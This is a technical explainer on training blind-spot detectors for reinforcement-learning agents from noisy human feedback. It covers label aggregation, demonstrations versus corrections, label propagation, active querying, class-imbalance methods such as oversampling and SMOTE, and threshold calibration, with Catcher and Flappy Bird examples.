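Suppose every observation's ten labels come from two encounters with five identical labels each. With direct feedback, the probability that a blind spot has no 1s rises from 11% to 0.8², or 64%, so the detector finds about 18 of the 50 blind spots. Mismatch labels give worse results because a harmless mismatch produces five false 1s in a row. Under the rates in the earlier example, the algorithm gives an observation with five 1s at least a 98% chance of being a blind spot. About 93 safe observations would reach that probability, along with 21 blind spots.

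A standard formula from survey statistics expresses the loss of information. If any two labels for an item have correlation ρ, then *N* labels are worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Zhang and Martinez measured this for language models judging whether an answer matched a reference. They asked seven models ten times about each item. On the half of their benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. An ordinary mixture of two binomials then underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings they tried. Its 95% intervals for the rate of false acceptance never contained the value computed from human labels. The beta-binomial version brought that coverage up to 90% on the balanced items.

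Correlations this high are unlikely in most blind-spot data, because separate visits to an intersection are less alike than repeated questions about the same text. In Catcher, labels aren't repeated within a single observation, but one falling fruit produces labels for many neighbouring observations, and all of them depend on whether that fruit is bad. The precision of the estimates of *b* and the prior therefore depends on the number of fruits, which can be far smaller than the number of labels.

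Keeping a single label per encounter, recorded as 1 if the overseer objected at any point, would remove most of the repetition but leave fewer labels. In the example above, only two labels per observation would remain, one fewer than the mixture requires.

### Separate matrices, priors and known answers

With a matrix for each person, the algorithm could discount an overseer who interrupts too often. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) shows that models of this kind are identifiable for almost all parameter values. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) estimates the matrices from how often pairs of people give each combination of labels. Pairs need less data than the triples that earlier methods used, but the people must label some of the same items.

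Ibrahim and colleagues' simpler algorithm also needs, for each class, someone who rarely gives that class's label to anything else. A careful overseer easily meets this requirement for the label 1. Nobody can meet it for the label 0, because even a perfect overseer gives 0s on 80% of visits to a blind spot. Ibrahim and colleagues offer a second, slower algorithm for cases without such people. Weighting overseers by ability also helps less if they are similar. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, proved for the simpler one-rate model that this weighting improves on majority voting only if people's abilities differ.

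Informative priors keep estimates away from 0 and 1 more gently than projection does. They add imaginary labels, so choosing them requires realistic estimates of how often hazards appear and how often people raise false alarms. Nobody can measure how often a hazard appears before finding it, but the overseer could measure the false-alarm rate by watching the agent in the original simulator, where its actions are known to be acceptable.

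Knowing the true class of some items would help more. Zhang and Martinez proved that two labels per item are then enough, provided that the items with known classes were chosen without regard to class. This condition is hard to meet outside a simulation because an overseer there can confirm blind spots but not safe observations, so nearly all the items with known classes would be blind spots.

Known answers may also do little to help classify individual observations. Zhang and Martinez found that the difference between the two classes' rates of positive labels almost completely determined how well a model could recover the true classes. When the difference was small, known answers improved the estimate of the prior but not the classification of individual observations. In the mismatch example, the difference is only 0.19 (0.24 − 0.05).

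### Models of item difficulty

GLAD, a 2009 method, assigns each person an ability and each item an ease, and the chance of a correct label depends on their product. As Singer and colleagues point out, this makes a person equally likely to label a given item correctly whichever class it belongs to. GLAD would therefore classify a blind spot with two 1s among ten labels as safe and treat the eight 0s as correct. With one overseer of positive ability and equal priors, it always picks the majority label.

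Singer and colleagues' own model, CC-Rasch, removes this restriction. The chance that person *r* labels item *i* correctly, if the item belongs to class *k*, is

σ(α*ᵣₖ* − β*ᵢₖ*),

where α is the person's ability in that class, β is the item's difficulty and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For blind spots, difficulty would mean how rarely the hazard appears, so the model could allow for unequal hazard rates.

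The paper's abstract mentions 33 datasets, but its main comparison covers 27, 16 of them with two classes. Besides the older methods, the researchers tested PLAT, which was designed for rare classes, and CrowdFM, a pretrained neural network for combining labels. Minority recall is recall on the rare class, and balanced accuracy is the average recall across classes. The last two columns cover the four two-class datasets where one class was at least three times as common as the other.

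| Method | Minority recall, all 16 | Balanced accuracy, all 16 | Minority recall, 4 imbalanced | Balanced accuracy, 4 imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| GLAD | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| CrowdFM | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| PLAT | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| CC-Rasch | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

CC-Rasch found more of the rare items than Dawid–Skene did, but on the imbalanced datasets its balanced accuracy was slightly lower. Four datasets are too few to rank methods this close. A small drop in recall on a very common class can also mean many false alarms while barely lowering balanced accuracy.

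The drawback is clearer in individual datasets. In a product classification dataset with three labels per item and about seven common items for each rare one, CC-Rasch raised minority recall from Dawid–Skene's 0.64 to 0.83. But macro F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, fell from 0.84 to 0.71. These figures imply that precision on the rare class dropped from about 0.82 to about 0.39. In a dataset on loneliness among older adults, the classes were split 19 to 1, as in the running example. CC-Rasch found 80% of the rare items and Dawid–Skene found 60%, but CC-Rasch's macro F1 was lower, at 0.49 compared with 0.63. Majority vote also found 80% and had the highest macro F1, 0.67, though the scores suggest that the dataset had only about five rare items.

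To be used on blind spots, CC-Rasch would need enough labels to estimate a separate difficulty for each observation, and ten labels from one overseer allow only a rough estimate. Singer and colleagues tested it on human labels of texts and images, where most labels are usually correct, so it may do worse when most labels at a blind spot are 0s.

They left out CCGPFL, another recent method, because it requires features for each item and many of their datasets had none. A blind-spot agent has such features, so it could use CCGPFL.

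## Which states the feedback reaches

Label aggregation can only clean up existing labels. If neither the agent nor the overseer visits an observation while the overseer is giving feedback, it gets no labels, and the classifier has to label it based on its similarity to other observations. The observations that get labels depend on whether the agent or the overseer is in control.

Suppose an overseer's demonstrations in the running example pass through 600 of the 1,000 observations, and these include only 10 of the 50 blind spots. Even if aggregation classifies all 600 correctly, it finds 20% of the blind spots. It also estimates a prior of 10/600, or about 1.7%, when the true prior is 5%. More labels for the same 600 observations would change neither number.

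### What demonstrators and correctors visit

In Catcher, the demonstrating overseer moves toward good fruit and away from bad fruit. The agent moves toward all fruit, so it ends up beneath bad fruit far more often. This leaves a gap in the feedback even at observations that the demonstrations visit many times. In the earlier blind spot, the paddle is one step to the left of a fruit on the right half of the screen. The overseer usually gets there only when the fruit is good, because it has already moved away from bad fruit. The agent records a 0 on these visits, so the blind spot collects a long run of 0s.

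In the running example, the hazard makes up 20% of visits, so the chance that none of ten direct labels covers it is 11%. If a careful demonstrator cuts that share to 2%, the chance rises to about 82%.

With corrections, the agent is the one moving, so the labels come from observations closer to bad fruit. In Flappy Bird, a demonstration shows the bird approaching a copper pipe low, while an agent under correction flies somewhat too high until the overseer brings it down. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) similarly argues that demonstrations used to train a policy may cover only the normal path, and that interventions add data from the riskier states around it.

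Corrections also miss the worst states, because the overseer steers the agent away before it reaches them. Ramakrishnan and colleagues noticed that when the agent began a game close to a blind spot, it had no signal to move away because the detector had no data from there.

A more vigilant supervisor widens this gap. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) showed supervisors the path a simulated car was about to take, so that they could step in before it reached danger. The researchers note that data from such early interventions differ substantially from what the car encounters when it drives alone.

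### Scores by type of feedback

Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured the effect in Catcher by training the same kind of detector on each type of feedback. The table gives F1 scores for labeled observations and for new, unlabeled ones.

| Feedback | Strict, labelled | Strict, new | Lenient, labelled | Lenient, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, direct labels | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
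| Random states, mismatch labels | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |
| Demonstrations scored by mismatch | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Demonstrations with review | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |

Coverage matters much more than false 1s here. Under the lenient overseer, switching from random states to demonstrations lowers the score on labelled observations from 0.837 to 0.209, although the agent scores mismatches in the same way in both cases. Removing the false 1s from random states hardly changes that score and lowers the one for new observations. The comparison is slightly uneven because the "labelled" columns cover different observations for each type of feedback, but this probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Unfortunately, the best results come from feedback on random states, the only kind that people would not naturally give.

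Under the strict overseer, corrections and both kinds of demonstration score almost the same. The overseer objects to the agent's first step toward a bad fruit and moves the paddle away, so the agent follows nearly the same path as a demonstrator and gets a 1 at the same moments. Review changes little because the overseer rejects almost every action that differs from its own.

The lenient overseer intervenes only when the paddle is dangerously close to a bad fruit, so corrections produce true 1s at exactly the observations that are blind spots under this standard. Demonstrations miss the most important blind spots because a demonstrator still moves away from the fruit at once.

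Review makes this worse because it turns the false 1s far from bad fruit into 0s, and demonstrations produce hardly any 1s close to the fruit. The few 1s that remain lead to the poor estimate of the prior described earlier. The false 1s may also have helped by accident, because they occur only on the right half of the screen, and a classifier that learns from them may extend its warnings to nearby observations that really are blind spots.

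A larger budget did not solve the problem. In a separate test with 50,000 labels from an optimal demonstrator, F1 was 0.134 on labelled observations and 0.258 on new ones. With the imperfect demonstrator, which chose at random among acceptable actions, the scores rose to 0.628 and 0.396. Its labels were more varied, but it probably also visited more states, and the test does not separate the two effects.

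### Carrying an unacceptable label forward

To fill the gap in corrections, Ramakrishnan and colleagues predicted where the agent would have gone if nobody had stopped it. The method has three steps:

1. Collect corrections as usual.
2. Use them to estimate a transition model, which predicts the next agent observation from the current one and the action.
3. For each label of 1, predict the next few observations along the agent's intended path and label them 1 too.

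Suppose the paddle is two columns to the left of a bad fruit and the agent is about to step right. The overseer objects and moves the paddle left. The agent records a 1, and the transition model then predicts that the paddle would have moved to one column from the fruit and then directly beneath it. Both positions also get a 1, although the agent never reached them. The researchers also suggest carrying the label further while giving it less weight at each step.

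They first checked how much the gap mattered by letting the agent play without interruption while the overseer only labelled its actions. The agent later earned much more reward with the resulting detector than with one trained on ordinary corrections, but this approach would be too dangerous outside a game. Propagation achieved similar reward in Catcher without sending the agent into danger, and in Flappy Bird it brought the reward closer to the best possible. The researchers did not report F1 scores for propagation, so it is unclear how many of the added labels were wrong.

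Some of the propagated labels could easily be wrong. If the prediction runs past the moment when a bad fruit lands, the next fruit may be on the left half of the screen, where every observation is safe. In the driving example, a car that fails to pull over for an ambulance soon reaches an empty road, and a propagated 1 would mark that road as a blind spot. One such label does a lot of damage if the aggregation step still treats every 1 as proof of a blind spot. Ramakrishnan and colleagues accept a small amount of overprediction because it makes the agent more cautious.

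Prediction is also easy in the two games because the type of fruit and the material of the pipe affect the rewards but not how the paddle or the bird moves. The agent can therefore predict its next observation without perceiving either the fruit type or the pipe material. On a real road, an ambulance moves through traffic differently from a large white car, so a model that cannot distinguish them would predict the wrong positions for one or the other.

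Cai and colleagues studied how far to carry a correction. When a supervisor takes over, their method assumes that the supervisor would also prefer the same correction to the agent's action in the next *L* predicted states. They proved a bound on how much worse the agent performs than the human:

*J*(human) − *J*(agent) = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist).

*J* is the expected total reward and ε is the remaining training error. δ_dist measures how much the states in the data differ from those the agent visits, and δ_pref measures how wrong the extended labels are. A larger *L* reduces the mismatch in states but makes the labels less accurate. In a driving simulator, the success rate rose as *L* increased from 2 steps to 4, which is only 0.4 seconds, and eventually fell as *L* increased further.

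With a simulated expert, the agent succeeded in 81% of test runs when it learned from the extended preferences, and in 42% when it only imitated the expert. With a real human supervisor, the full method succeeded in 76% of runs and the best alternative in 46%. These results support carrying corrections forward, but they come from training a driving policy, which an occasional wrong preference may harm little. In blind-spot detection, one false 1 can be enough to flag a safe observation.

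### Adding corrections to demonstrations

The second remedy is to keep the demonstrations and ask the overseer for a limited monitoring session. In Catcher, Ramakrishnan and colleagues kept 250 demonstration labels fixed and added increasing numbers of corrections. F1 on labelled observations improved considerably. They attribute this to corrections having no action-mismatch noise, which makes them easier for Dawid–Skene to separate. The better labels in turn improved predictions for new observations. Reward also rose in Catcher and in Flappy Bird, where they used 1,000 demonstration labels.

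It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the mixture itself. Some of it may have come from having more labels, since the data set grew with every correction. In the Catcher reward test, the researchers also propagated the corrections forward, so that test combined both remedies. They compared the mixture with demonstrations alone but not with corrections alone, so the demonstrations may have contributed little.

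Mixing also creates a problem for aggregation. If one of an observation's ten demonstration labels is a 1, the rates in the earlier mismatch example give the observation a 3% chance of being a blind spot. If the 1 instead came from a correction by an overseer who never errs, the chance is 100%. A single confusion matrix cannot represent this difference, but the original Dawid–Skene method could, by treating demonstrations and corrections as two observers with separate matrices.

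The order of the feedback may also matter. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) simulated several types of feedback to teach agents to avoid harmful side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. Corrections alone needed fewer labels to work than the other types did. In a box-pushing task, demonstrations followed by corrections reduced harm with a smaller feedback budget than the reverse order, but the reverse order worked better in the vase task.

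### Choosing where to ask

An agent could also use its label budget on the situations where feedback would be most useful, which is called active learning. In ordinary active learning, a program picks single examples for a person to label. Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed, as future work, that a blind-spot agent ask for whole trajectories, meaning complete runs of states and actions. To choose one, the agent would have to predict which states each run might pass through and how much it would learn from them together.

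Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method of this kind, partly because risky situations may be rare in ordinary demonstrations. Their program chooses a starting state, and an expert continues from there. It picks the state that should provide the most information about whether its own choices are correct, nearly correct or wrong. An earlier method instead favoured states where the expert's actions were hard to predict. One test included a "jail" that the agent could not leave, where every action was equally good and the expert therefore chose at random. The earlier method selected the jail for every query and learned nothing useful, while the new one found the best policy within 10 queries in all 16 runs.

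The tests used small grids and simulated experts, and the program perceived every state fully and was uncertain only about the rewards. A blind-spot agent could at most request a demonstration near a large white vehicle, and an ambulance would appear only by chance. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has the same limitation for this purpose, because its robot requests demonstrations about features it already has but that earlier feedback did not cover well.

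In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) compared ways of choosing which robot recordings to label. They recorded 500 attempts at simulated tasks by each of three robot policies and marked the moments when the robot was failing. A detector trained without these labels first scored every moment. The researchers then used labels only from the recordings where it was most uncertain on average, up to a budget of 15%. They measured the probability that the final detector scored a failing moment higher than a normal one. On new tasks, a simple network reached 0.91 for the first policy, compared with 0.78 when the recordings were chosen at random. The corresponding figures were 0.86 and 0.73 for the second policy, and 0.63 and 0.64 for the third.

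Failures were common in these recordings, with the three policies failing in 19% to 46% of attempts. Uncertainty is a less useful guide when failures are rare. In the running example, a blind spot with ten 0s has an estimated probability of about 0.006. Its entropy, the measure of uncertainty used in *FailureSpot*, is therefore only about 5% of the maximum, and the agent would ask about it last. *RECALL* (2026) collects recovery data when a predictor indicates that a robot needs help, so it would also collect no data on failures that the predictor misses.

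Anand and Saisubramanian reduce this risk by grouping similar states and asking about at least one state from every group in each round. Groups where the feedback contradicted the agent's model get more questions in the next round. A rare hazard could still go unnoticed for many rounds, but the agent would keep asking about states in every group. Anand and Saisubramanian did not test the method on hazards that the agent could not perceive.

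People can also label dangerous states without anyone entering them. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on safe human trajectories to simulate a 3D environment, then used the simulation to collect human feedback for a reward model. Contractors provided all the human data. The resulting agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning. To detect blind spots this way, the simulation would have to show people hazards that the agent cannot perceive, which requires recordings with more detail than the agent's observations.

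## Training a detector when blind spots are rare

If 250 labels fall at random on the 1,000 observations in the running example, about 779 observations receive no label, including about 39 of the 50 blind spots. The classifier has to predict the class of these observations from the features of the labelled ones.

Training a detector is harder when blind spots are rare, because labelling everything safe is 95% accurate in the running example. Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that a model with few blind spots to learn from will do this. It can happen even when the classifier has learned something useful. Suppose all 50 blind spots are among 250 observations that the classifier can recognise by their features. The best estimate of the risk is then 20% for those observations and 0% for the rest. Both figures are correct, but with the usual cutoff of 0.5 the classifier flags nothing. In *The harm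 of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) simulated medical data where 1% of patients had the event, and with a cutoff of 0.5 their models typically found none of those patients.

### The published recipe

Ramakrishnan and colleagues used a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees. Each tree splits the data by asking questions about the features, such as whether the fruit is to the right of column 10, and learns from its own random sample of the examples. The forest averages the trees' predictions. The training has six steps, which are the same in the 2018 and 2020 papers:

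1. Give each labelled observation its estimated class from Dawid–Skene, and weight it by the confidence of that estimate.
2. Draw random combinations of the forest's settings, or hyperparameters, such as how deep the trees may grow.
3. Score each combination by three-fold cross-validation "with oversampled data". Cross-validation divides the examples into three parts, trains on two and tests on the third, and repeats this until each part has been the test once. The score is the average F1.
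4. Keep the combination with the highest score, and set aside 30% of the labelled observations.
5. In the remaining 70%, repeat the blind-spot examples until the two classes are equally common, and train the final forest.
6. Use the 30% to choose the threshold.

In the mismatch example, weighting by confidence lowers the share of false blind spots among the positive examples only from 33% to 29%. Aggregation marks 33 observations as blind spots, and 11 of them are false. Most of the false ones have a confidence of 0.55, but so do more than half of the 22 real ones.

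The search for settings also relies on these estimated classes, because the agent has no others. A forest that found all 50 blind spots with no false alarms would match only 22 of the 33 estimated positives, giving it a cross-validation F1 of 0.53, while a forest that reproduced the estimated classes exactly, including their errors, would score 1. The search therefore selects for agreement with Dawid–Skene, which is a good guide only when the aggregation is accurate.

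### Copies on both sides of the split

Neither paper specifies whether Ramakrishnan and colleagues copied the blind spots before or after dividing the data into three parts. The phrase "with oversampled data" could mean either, but the code published with the 2020 paper should show which they did. In the final round, however, they set aside the 30% before copying anything.

The order of copying and splitting matters because copies made before the split end up in both the training and the test data, an error known as leakage. Balancing 50 blind spots against 950 safe observations takes 19 copies of each blind spot. If these are divided at random among three equal parts, the chance that a copy in the test part has no other copy in the two training parts is (1/3)^18, or about one in 390 million. The forest can then identify practically every test blind spot because it was trained on a copy of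 it.

In *Cross-Validation for Imbalanced Datasets*, Santos, Soares and colleagues (2018) measured the effect on 86 datasets using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. When they copied examples before splitting the data, the AUC was only 0.018 lower on test data than on training data. When they split first and copied only within the training part, the gap was 0.097. The gap is smaller when copying comes first because the test data then contains examples the classifier has already seen, so it isn't evidence of better generalisation. Santos and colleagues found the mistake of copying before splitting mostly in applied papers that weren't mainly about imbalance.

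If the blind-spot experiments had this leak, the search would have chosen settings that make forests memorise their training data, and such forests are likely to do worst on new observations. The leak would not have inflated the published F1 scores, because the experimenters scored the finished detector against the game's true list of blind spots.

The test data should keep its original proportions, even if it shares no copies with the training data, because balancing it inflates F1. For example, a detector that finds 80% of blind spots and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe observations has an F1 of 0.58 when blind spots make up 5% of the test data and 0.86 when they make up half.

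Labels for observations of the same falling fruit can cause a subtler leak, because neighbouring observations may share an aggregation error. If these neighbours are split between the training and test data, a prediction that repeats the error is scored as correct. Keeping neighbouring observations in the same set would reduce this problem.

### Oversampling and its alternatives

Repeating blind-spot examples is called random oversampling. To compare it with the alternatives, it helps to look at the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. A common choice is log loss, which is −log *p* for a blind spot and −log(1 − *p*) for a safe observation, where *p* is the predicted probability of a blind spot. In the area with 50 blind spots and 200 safe observations, the total is

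50 × (−log *p*) + 200 × (−log(1 − *p*)),

which is smallest at *p* = 50/250 = 0.20. Each method changes this sum in its own way.

| Method | What changes | Blind-spot term | Safe term | Best *p* in the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 50 × (−log *p*) | 200 × (−log(1 − *p*)) | 0.20 |
| Random oversampling | Each blind spot appears 19 times | 950 × (−log *p*) | 200 × (−log(1 − *p*)) | 0.83 |
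| Class weights | Each blind spot's loss counts 19 times | 950 × (−log *p*) | 200 × (−log(1 − *p*)) | 0.83 |
| Random undersampling | Only 50 of the 950 safe observations remain | 50 × (−log *p*) | about 10.5 × (−log(1 − *p*)) | 0.83 |
| SMOTE | 900 artificial blind spots join the 50 real ones | 950 × (−log *p*), if all fall in the area | 200 × (−log(1 − *p*)) | about 0.83 |
| Focal loss (γ = 2) | Examples that are already easy count less | 50 × (1 − *p*)² × (−log *p*) | 200 × *p*² × (−log(1 − *p*)) | 0.37 |

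The first four balancing methods all multiply the odds of a blind spot by 19. With a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier then flags all 250 observations in the area. It finds every blind spot with a precision of 0.20, and its accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. But a classifier trained on the original data would flag the same observations if the cutoff were lowered to 0.1.

Undersampling discards 900 safe observations. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' smallest samples with 1% events, it left about 25 patients with the event and 25 without, and ordinary logistic regression with 24 predictors often failed to find a solution.

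SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new examples on the line between a rare example *x* and one of its nearest rare neighbours *v*:

new example = *x* + φ(*v* − *x*), with φ drawn at random between 0 and 1.

SMOTE's synthetic examples give the classifier more variety than plain copies do, although the gain may be small. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2026) proved in *Do We Need Rebalancing Strategies?* that SMOTE with its default settings tends towards copying the original examples as the dataset grows. SMOTE commonly uses five neighbours, so it needs at least six examples labelled 1. A budget of 250 direct labels would be expected to yield only two or three.

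Focal loss comes from image recognition, where programs must find a few objects among many easy patches of background. The factor (1 − *p*)² shrinks the loss of a blind spot that the model already predicts confidently, and *p*² does the same for safe observations. Focal loss requires a model that learns by gradually reducing a loss, such as a neural network, so it can't be used directly in a standard random forest.

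### How copying multiplies a wrong label

With mismatch labels, the classifier receives 33 positives and 967 negatives, so balancing the classes requires about 29 copies of each positive. The 11 false blind spots among the positives become about 320 examples. The 28 real blind spots that aggregation missed stay among the negatives, where each still counts once.

Suppose a forest groups 20 similar observations. All are safe, but one is mislabeled as a blind spot. Without copying, the group's estimated risk is 5%. With 29 copies of the mislabeled observation, it is 29/48, or 60%, so one error flags the whole group at a cutoff of 0.5. A higher cutoff may keep the group from being flagged, but the detector would also miss real blind spots whose scores are no higher than the group's.

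Copying also weakens two of a random forest's protections against individual errors. Each tree normally learns from a random sample, drawn with replacement, that misses any given example about 37% of the time. An example with 29 copies appears in practically every tree's sample. Many forests also require a minimum number of examples in each final group, perhaps five, so that no group rests on a single case. Copies of one observation can meet that minimum. Class weights avoid both problems if the forest applies them after sampling and counts only actual examples toward the minimum, although a wrong label still has 29 times the normal weight in every tree whose sample includes it.

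SMOTE can turn label errors into new mislabeled examples. If a third of the positives are mislabeled and the errors are scattered at random, about 56% of the artificial examples are built from at least one mislabeled positive. Errors may instead cluster, as the harmless mismatches in Catcher do. Many artificial examples would then lie between false blind spots.

### Correcting the loss for wrong labels

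If the error rates are known, the loss can compensate for them. Natarajan and colleagues proposed a method for this in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). It assumes class-conditional noise, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the example's true class. Let *e*₁ be the chance that a blind spot receives the class "safe" and *e*₀ the chance that a safe observation receives the class "blind spot". Write ℓ₁ for the ordinary loss if the observation is a blind spot and ℓ₀ for the loss if it is safe. The corrected losses are

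for an observation marked as a blind spot: [(1 − *e*₀)ℓ₁ − *e*₁ℓ₀] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)

for an observation marked as safe: [(1 − *e*₁)ℓ₀ − *e*₀ℓ₁] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁).

The formulas come from requiring the corrected loss to be right on average. A true blind spot keeps its mark with probability 1 − *e*₁ and loses it with probability *e*₁, so the corrected loss averaged over these two outcomes must equal ℓ₁. The same requirement for safe observations gives a second equation, and the two equations determine both corrected losses.

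In the mismatch example, aggregation misses 28 of the 50 blind spots, so *e*₁ = 0.56, and it wrongly marks 11 of the 950 safe observations as blind spots, so *e*₀ ≈ 0.012. An observation marked as a blind spot has a loss of 2.31ℓ₁ − 1.31ℓ₀, and one marked as safe has a loss of 1.03ℓ₀ − 0.03ℓ₁. If every observation has the same prediction, the total loss over the 33 marked as blind spots and the 967 marked as safe is 50ℓ₁ + 950ℓ₀, the same as with the true classes.

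A forest can apply an equivalent correction to the share of positives in a group:

estimated true share = (observed share − *e*₀) / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁).

In the area with 250 observations, aggregation is expected to mark about 24, or 9.7%. The formula then gives (0.097 − 0.012)/0.428, or 20%, which is correct.

The correction also magnifies chance variation. One extra positive among 20 observations raises the observed share by 5 percentage points and the corrected share by nearly 12. The negative terms are also a problem for a flexible model, because it can keep lowering the total loss by growing more and more certain about the examples marked as blind spots.

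For blind spots, the main weakness is the assumption of class-conditional noise. Aggregation misses rare hazards more often than frequent ones, and false positives are concentrated where harmless mismatches are common. A correction that uses one *e*₀ for the whole screen would subtract too much on the left half of Catcher and too little on the right.

The classifier could instead use the probabilities from Dawid–Skene directly. An observation with a 55% chance of being a blind spot would enter the training data twice, as a blind spot with weight 0.55 and as a safe observation with weight 0.45. The published method keeps only the first copy. With both copies, the blind-spot probabilities of all 1,000 observations correctly add up to 50, the true number of blind spots. But they average only about 10% in the risky area, where the true share is 20%, because Dawid–Skene assumes a 5% prior everywhere.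 Estimating the classes and the classifier together, as Raykar and colleagues did, would address this.

### Evidence for and against resampling

Most of the evidence on resampling, which includes oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE, comes from medicine. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested all three with logistic regression in 24 simulated scenarios, each repeated 2,000 times. Resampling did not raise the median AUC in any scenario, and it made the models greatly overestimate patients' risks. The calibration intercept measures this error. It is 0 when predictions are right on average and negative when they are too high. The median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03 without resampling. With resampling, they were −4.5 or lower when 1% of patients had the event, so the models overstated the odds at least 90-fold. This is about the expected size, because balancing classes of 1% and 99%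 multiplies the odds by 99.

The real example used data from 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. At a cutoff of 0.5, a model trained on the original data found 31% of the cancers in the test set. Either resampling or lowering the cutoff to 0.192 raised this to between 69% and 75%, with similar numbers of false alarms.

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the test to other methods, including random forests. In their most imbalanced scenarios, 2% of patients had the event, leaving about 18 to 144 positives for training. Resampling again exaggerated risk for most methods, but it slightly improved the forests' AUC. With 20% events, a forest trained on copied examples kept its probabilities accurate. Carriero and colleagues did not explain this exception, but possibly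 deep trees separate the copied examples from their neighbours, so the copies have little effect on predictions elsewhere.

The exception did not hold for real patients. Carriero and colleagues trained models on 976 patients, 166 of whom died, to predict death after admission to intensive care. The random forest trained on the original data had the best AUC of all 30 models, and the forest trained on copied examples overestimated the risk of death.

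Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, asked whether the quality of the classifier matters. They compared seven classifiers on 73 datasets, though a random forest was not among them. The strongest were XGBoost and CatBoost, which build trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. SMOTE raised the average AUC of a simple neural network from 0.673 to 0.804 and that of a single decision tree from 0.790 to 0.808, but CatBoost's went from 0.889 to 0.887. The F1 scores show how much depends on the cutoff:

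| Classifier | Original data, cutoff 0.5 | Copied examples, cutoff 0.5 | Original data, tuned cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 0.188 | 0.398 | 0.303 |
| Decision tree | 0.443 | 0.467 | 0.471 |
| XGBoost | 0.436 | 0.508 | 0.515 |
| CatBoost | 0.444 | 0.525 | 0.532 |

For the three tree-based classifiers in the table, tuning the cutoff did as well as copying examples. Elor and Averbuch-Elor recommend tuning because it requires training only one model. They still advise resampling when the cutoff cannot be changed or only a weak classifier is available.

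Other studies have also found that resampling helps in some settings. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a study of deaths after heart surgery, cites Yang and colleagues, who found that a mixture of resampling methods improved the detection of rare deaths and generalised better to outside data. It also cites Welvaars and colleagues, who found that resampling could raise the AUC of some algorithms but often made their probabilities unreliable.

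Much of the disagreement about resampling arises because people use models for different purposes. A doctor who tells a patient that the risk is 5% needs that probability to be accurate, and resampling usually distorts it. Someone who only needs a list of the riskiest cases can tolerate distorted probabilities if the ranking improves. Resampling clearly improves the ranking for weak classifiers, gives small and inconsistent gains for random forests, and gives none for the strongest boosted trees.

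### With a few dozen noisy positives

Carriero and colleagues' simulations come closest to blind-spot detection because they used a random forest with only a few dozen positives. But their labels were correct and their patients were independent. In the mismatch example, a third of the positive labels are wrong, so the small gain found in the simulations could easily disappear when each error has 29 copies.

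The published method also needs oversampling less than most, because it chooses its own threshold. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the same training for all three aggregation methods, so their experiments do not show what oversampling contributed. The obvious comparison is with a forest trained on the original proportions, with its threshold chosen in the same way. The search over settings could also include a moderate class weight, such as 3 instead of 29.

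With so few positives, the search is unreliable. Three-fold cross-validation puts only 11 of the 33 positives in each part, so finding one more raises recall on that part by 9 percentage points. If the search tries many combinations, the best score may be due to chance. Trying fewer combinations and repeating the cross-validation with different splits would help.

None of these techniques can make up for uninformative features. *Impact of Nature of Medical Data on Machine and Deep Learning* describes a medical dataset in which SMOTE made 62 artificial patients from 20 real ones. The rare patients were scattered among the others, and no classifier found even 5% of them. Similar classifiers found over 73% of the rare cases in a financial dataset.

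When the features are informative, checking the positives may be the best use of further effort. In the mismatch example, the 33 positives come from about 115 mismatches. An overseer who reviewed all of these mismatches would add about 1% to the labels already collected, and could remove all 11 false blind spots before training the forest. Reviewing the demonstrations in Catcher spoiled the estimate of the prior, but this review would not, because it would come after aggregation.

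## Calibration and the choice of a threshold

The forest learned from data in which half of the examples were blind spots, so its scores are usually too high to serve as probabilities. The agent can either correct the scores or choose a threshold that allows for the error. Ramakrishnan and colleagues took the second approach, and in one of their experiments a badly chosen threshold reduced the agent's reward more than a poor ranking of the observations did.

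### Undoing the balance

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an observation is a blind spot are the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the observation's features are among blind spots than among safe observations. Copying blind spots changes the prior odds and leaves the likelihood ratio alone. The correction is therefore

true odds = odds after balancing × (true prior odds / training prior odds).

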